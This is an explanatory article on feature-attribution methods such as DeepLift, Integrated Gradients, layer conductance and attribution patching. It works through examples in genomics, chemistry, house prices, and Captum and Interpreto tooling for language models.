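Biologists often use DeepLift to find motifs, the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. A model learns to predict binding from a sequence, and DeepLift's scores show which letters of the sequence the model relied on. The 2017 DeepLift paper tested the method on simulated DNA with known motifs, but with real data, biologists use it to discover motifs that aren't yet known.

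Speed is one reason for choosing DeepLift. Comparing each of 100,000 sequences with 20 shuffled baselines gives 2 million pairs of input and baseline. DeepLift handles each pair in one pass, while Integrated Gradients with 50 steps would need 50 gradients per pair, or 100 million in total.

The scores for a single sequence are noisy, so researchers look for patterns that recur. They cut out short stretches with high scores, group similar ones and average each group into a motif. Researchers did this with BPNet, the model in the tangermeme comparison, for four proteins in mouse stem cells. They found that one of the proteins, Nanog, tends to bind at sites spaced about one turn of the DNA helix apart. They then edited the DNA of living cells and confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the proteins cooperate. Such checks matter because, as the GATA2 example showed, a missing DeepLift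 rule can produce a convincing motif that the model did not use.

### A design flaw in a chemistry model

Sundararajan and colleagues also explained networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. The input describes each atom by its type and each pair of atoms by their bond or distance, and the baseline sets all these numbers to zero. In one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, completeness implies that the atoms themselves contributed about 57%.

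In a different version of the network, several atoms in the same molecule had exactly the same score, even though they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network's design didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond always contributed equally.

In propylamine, a chain of three carbon atoms followed by a nitrogen atom, such a network would give the second and third carbons the same score because each has two single bonds, not counting bonds to hydrogen. But only the third is next to the nitrogen, and a chemist would expect that to matter.

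Integrated Gradients is a good choice for this kind of investigation because it satisfies the symmetry axiom, which means a flaw like this has to produce equal scores. Two scores can also be equal by chance, so confirming the flaw still required inspecting the network. DeepLift doesn't satisfy the axiom, so it could have hidden the pattern.

### House prices

With tabular data, the baseline can be a real row or an average one. Captum's tutorials include a regression model of California house prices. For a simpler, made-up example, suppose a model multiplies a house's floor area by the local price per square metre. It predicts $500,000 for a 100 m² house at $5,000 per square metre, and $320,000 for the baseline, an average house of 80 m² at $4,000. The scores should account for the $180,000 difference.

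Along the straight line between the two houses, the average price per square metre is $4,500 and the average area is 90 m². Integrated Gradients therefore gives

area: 20 · $4,500 = $90,000 and location: $1,000 · 90 = $90,000.

Input times gradient gives each feature the full price of $500,000, so the scores add up to twice what the house costs.

Categorical features are one-hot encoded, as the letters of DNA are. Moving from a suburban baseline to a house in the city centre therefore changes two columns, and the score for location is the sum of their scores.

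### Layer and neuron attribution

Conductance extends Integrated Gradients to the neurons of a hidden layer. As the input moves along the line from the baseline, it adds up how much the output changes because of each hidden neuron:

conductance of h = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · ∂h/∂xi dt,

with both derivatives taken at the point x′ + t(x − x′). By the chain rule, the sum over i is just the rate at which h changes along the line, so this equals ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · (dh/dt) dt. If all the information passes through the layer, the conductances of its neurons add up to F(x) − F(x′).

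In the example network at (3, 1), the output responds to h1 and h2 only in the second half of the line. There, h1 rises at a rate of 3 and h2 at a rate of 1, so their conductances are 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 and −1 · 0.5 = −0.5. Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes this method and several others, which give different scores for the same two neurons. These are the exact values:

| Class | What it computes | h1 | h2 |
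|---|---|---|---|
| `LayerGradientXActivation` | Gradient at the input times the neuron's value | 2 | −1 |
| `InternalInfluence` | Average gradient along the line between the inputs | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| `LayerConductance` | Gradient times the neuron's own change, added up along that line | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| `LayerIntegratedGradients` | Integrated Gradients with the layer's values as features | 2 | −1 |

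The last two classes both satisfy completeness but follow different paths. As the input moves in a straight line, h2 rises at once, while h1 stays at 0 until the input is a third of the way along. `LayerIntegratedGradients` instead moves the hidden values in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). On that path, h1 is always larger than h2, so the last ReLU stays on.

Neuron attribution scores the inputs with respect to a single hidden neuron, such as h1 in the same network. Integrated Gradients with h1 as the target gives x1 a score of 2, because x1 raised h1 from 0 to 2. Captum's `NeuronConductance` gives x1 a score of 1.5 for the same neuron, because it measures only the part of x1's effect on the output that passes through h1.

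In *Case Study*, Li, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) studied a retinopathy network by applying Integrated Gradients to its intermediate layers. They filtered out units with low scores, leaving a smaller set to examine.

### Why tokens need a layer method

A language model's input is a list of whole numbers, each giving a token's position in the vocabulary. Integrated Gradients can't use these numbers directly. Halfway between token 300 and token 500 is token 400, which may be an unrelated word. The model also uses each number only to look up an embedding, and a lookup has no gradient. Users therefore apply `LayerIntegratedGradients` to the embedding layer, whose output serves as the features.

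The baseline is also a list of token numbers. If the user doesn't supply one, `LayerIntegratedGradients` uses token 0 at every position and looks up its embedding. In GPT-2 that token is an exclamation mark, so the default baseline is a row of exclamation marks, not the all-zero embedding that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

Points on a straight line between two word embeddings usually don't correspond to any word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, describes a variant of Integrated Gradients called Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, which follows a curved path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words. According to the notes, it does better than the straight-line method on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

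### Captum's tools for language models

`LLMGradientAttribution` wraps a layer method to explain generated text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it along with `LLMAttribution`, a matching class for perturbation methods. The gradient class first supported only `LayerIntegratedGradients`. Version 0.8.0 added `LayerGradientXActivation` and `LayerGradientShap`, according to the release notes at Ecosyste.ms. The gradient class doesn't support DeepLift.

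```python
from captum.attr import (LayerIntegratedGradients,
                         LLMGradientAttribution, TextTokenInput)

method = LayerIntegratedGradients(model, model.model.embed_tokens)
explainer = LLMGradientAttribution(method, tokenizer)
prompt = TextTokenInput("The capital of France is", tokenizer)
result = explainer.attribute(prompt)
```

Without a target text, the model generates up to 25 tokens and the class explains those. Captum's source code for the class then does the following for each generated token:

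1. Append the tokens generated so far to the prompt.
2. Take the logarithm of the next token's probability as the target.
3. Run the attribution method on the embedding layer.
4. Drop the scores of the earlier generated tokens, and sum the rest over the embedding dimensions to get one score per prompt token.

The result is a table with a row for each generated token and a column for each prompt token. Adding the rows together gives each prompt token a score for the whole generated text.

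With `LayerIntegratedGradients`, each row of scores adds up to the change in a generated token's log-probability when the real prompt replaces the baseline prompt and the earlier generated tokens stay the same. If the real prompt raises the token's probability from 1% to 50%, the row adds up to ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9.

Log-probabilities also avoid the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret found in logits.

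The cost grows with the length of the generated text. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial, has an example with 18 prompt tokens and 15 generated ones. With default settings, explaining it takes roughly this much computation:

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| `LayerGradientXActivation` | 15 forward and backward |
| `LayerGradientShap`, 5 samples | 75 forward and backward |
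| `LayerIntegratedGradients`, 50 steps | 750 forward and backward |
| `FeatureAblation`, one generated token at a time | 285 forward |
| `FeatureAblation`, whole text at once | 19 forward |

Ablating tokens one by one takes less compute than Integrated Gradients here because the prompt is short. For a 2,000-token prompt and a one-token answer, ablation takes 2,001 forward passes, while Integrated Gradients takes 50 steps. The last row of the table uses `forward_in_tokens=False`, an option that Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes as more efficient but liable to change the logits slightly.

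Users who don't need a separate row for each generated token can reduce the 750 passes of Integrated Gradients to 50 by passing a function that returns the summed log-probability directly to `LayerIntegratedGradients`. Because the method is linear, the scores for the summed log-probability equal the sum of the rows.

The tutorial's gradient example explains why a Llama 2 model would continue "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" with golf, hiking and cooking. The highest-scoring word was "lives", which is hard to interpret. The tutorial doesn't test the result by changing that word.

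Perturbation methods can test more natural changes to a prompt because they can replace whole phrases. Miglani and colleagues replaced the name, city, state, job and pronoun in this prompt with alternatives, such as another city. Of the original phrases, "Palm Coast" increased the likelihood of golf the most (1.08), and it made hiking less likely (−0.88). The name and the pronoun both made golf more likely and cooking less likely, which suggests a gender stereotype.

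In another example, the prompt contained four sample film reviews with labels, followed by a new, positive review for the model to classify. All four samples made the correct answer less likely. The largest drop, −0.28, came from a positive sample that closely resembled the new review.

The gradient class accepts only text tokens. For models that also take images as input, Captum has a tutorial that explains a description of a car photograph by Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model. The tutorial divides the photograph into 14 segments, removes them one at a time, and then draws a heatmap for selected words, such as "Volkswagen Beetle".

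### Interpreto and Inseq

Interpreto, the library that Poché and colleagues present, is an alternative for language models from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models. Its six gradient methods are Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, GradientShap, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad with squares and VarGrad. The defaults differ from Captum's in ways that affect the scores:

| | Captum's `LLMGradientAttribution` | Interpreto |
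|---|---|---|
| Target | Log-probability | Logit, with probability and log-probability as options |
| Unit that gets a score | Token | Word, with token and sentence as options |
| Text classifiers | Through Captum's ordinary classes | Same interface as for generated text |
| Typical computation | 50 steps per generated token for Integrated Gradients | 5 to 20 gradients |

Words are easier to read than tokens, which are often only parts of words. Explaining logits by default is less helpful, because logits are ambiguous. Poché and colleagues chose this default because softmax makes each class's score depend on the others, but users who want to know why a model preferred one word to another need a score that depends on both.

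Captum's `LLMAttribution` lets users define phrases or whole sentences as features. Its gradient class doesn't let users control the size of the scored units, and Poché and colleagues' comparison of libraries lists this limitation for Captum as a whole.

Interpreto can also look for concepts, which are recurring patterns in a model's hidden values. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user debugs an emotion classifier that makes wrong predictions even though the highlighted words look sensible. The concepts suggest that the model confuses fear with sadness, and the cause turns out to be that two data sources number the class labels differently. Word scores alone would not have revealed this, since the model was relying on the right words.

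Users can apply DeepLift to generated text with Inseq. Inseq's source code, *gradient attribution*, imports DeepLift and most of the library's other gradient methods from Captum, so the problems with layer normalisation and attention apply there too.

### Components inside language models

Researchers also want to know which parts of a language model produce an answer, such as its attention heads or its MLP layers, which process each token separately. The standard test is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one important detail, copy one component's value from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so testing every component of a large model takes a long time.

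Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. For a component with value a in the first run and a′ in the second, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a.

This is a gradient times a difference from a baseline, and it has the same weakness as input times gradient. In the example network, if the first input is (3, 1) and the second is (0, 0), the estimate for h1 is (0 − 2) · 1 = −2. But setting h1 to 0 lowers the output only from 1 to 0, an effect of −1, because the last ReLU already outputs 0 once h1 has fallen halfway.

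If only h1 changes, Integrated Gradients attributes exactly −1 to it. If h1 and h2 change together, it attributes −2 to h1 and 1 to h2. These add up to the total change, but −2 is not the effect of changing h1 alone. The same applies to changing all the attention heads together, the option in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that takes less compute.

*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects of patching, while the LRP estimates had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement is this large only for some components, but it shows that plain gradients, though quick to compute,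 can be useless inside a deep transformer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced effects between thousands of internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute and treated the attention weights and normalisation as constants, much as the LRP variant CP-LRP does. This makes the effect of one feature on the next linear, so multiplying a feature's value by the gradient gives its exact contribution within the substitute model.

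When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output Sacramento, which confirmed that the intermediate step mattered. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method holds the attention weights constant, its traces also don't show why the model attended to one word instead of another.
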